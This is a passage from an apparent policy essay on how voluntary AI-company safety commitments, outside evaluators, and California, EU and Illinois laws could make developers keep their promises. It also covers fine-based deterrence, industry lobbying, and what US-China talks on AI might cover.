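The signatories do say that they "will" meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This is a small commitment, but institutionalists would take it seriously as a basis for a stricter agreement later. The companies could instead use the meetings to settle on standards they already follow.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the company committed to admitting third-party evaluators without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to do the same. This is the closest the companies have come to reciprocity, although their matching commitments cover access for evaluators and not the speed of development.

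Such evaluators could shorten the time a company can race in secret, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but only if they may tell someone what they find. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also dismiss them or restrict what they review. When Anthropic earlier committed to roughly yearly outside reviews, it limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as Stelling and colleagues note. A reviewer could confirm that the company had held the required meetings and filed the required reports without assessing whether the model was safe.

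Laws remove that choice, but they differ in who decides what the company must do. California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them for violating their own. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their written promises but also to write fewer of them, because a company can reduce its legal risk by replacing "will" with "may" without changing what it does.

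The EU's law is less exposed to this problem. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which sets criteria that their frameworks must meet. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. An Illinois law adds audits, which would be most useful where the auditor can check a company against a standard that the company did not write.

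The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a required safeguard and releasing a model early. If it has an even chance of being caught, California's maximum fine for one violation would cost it $500,000 on average and the EU's $150 million, so only the EU's would deter it. Neither would if the chance of being caught fell below one in three. Deterrence therefore requires both the information that evaluators and auditors collect and a regulator who can act on it.

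### Who decides what governments ask for

State backing can make a company's promise more credible, as it has begun to do in Europe, but a government can also withdraw it. Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, while the companies' voluntary promises of 2023 formally remained in place. In September 2026, the federal government chose "should" over "shall". This fits the realist expectation that rivalry with other states will outweigh restraint at home, although it may also reflect a general dislike of regulation.

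According to GovAI, companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This helped turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty within a few years, much as institutionalists hope that shallow agreements will lead to deeper ones. But it also means lawmakers started from documents in which companies had decided which risks to cover and how much discretion to keep.

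Lawmakers could still ask for more than any one company offers by requiring the best practice that Stelling and colleagues found on each criterion. No company could then say that the whole industry considered any of these measures impossible. But some of the best practices come from smaller developers, which may find it easy to promise things they will never have to do.

Companies also lobby. The Future of Life Institute reports that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The institute has its own position on that legislation, but the companies have a conflict of interest regardless, because governments depend on them to learn what is technically possible and they gain if the answer is that little is possible.

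The same dependence probably affects what governments ask of each other. The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed testing methods and incident reports, which leading companies already produce in some form, so those companies could accept an agreement on either. A cap on training runs, by contrast, would cost them revenue, and no company has offered to accept one alone. If a government proposed such a cap abroad against the wishes of its own companies, and then enforced it at home, that would be good evidence that companies do not set the limits of what states can agree.
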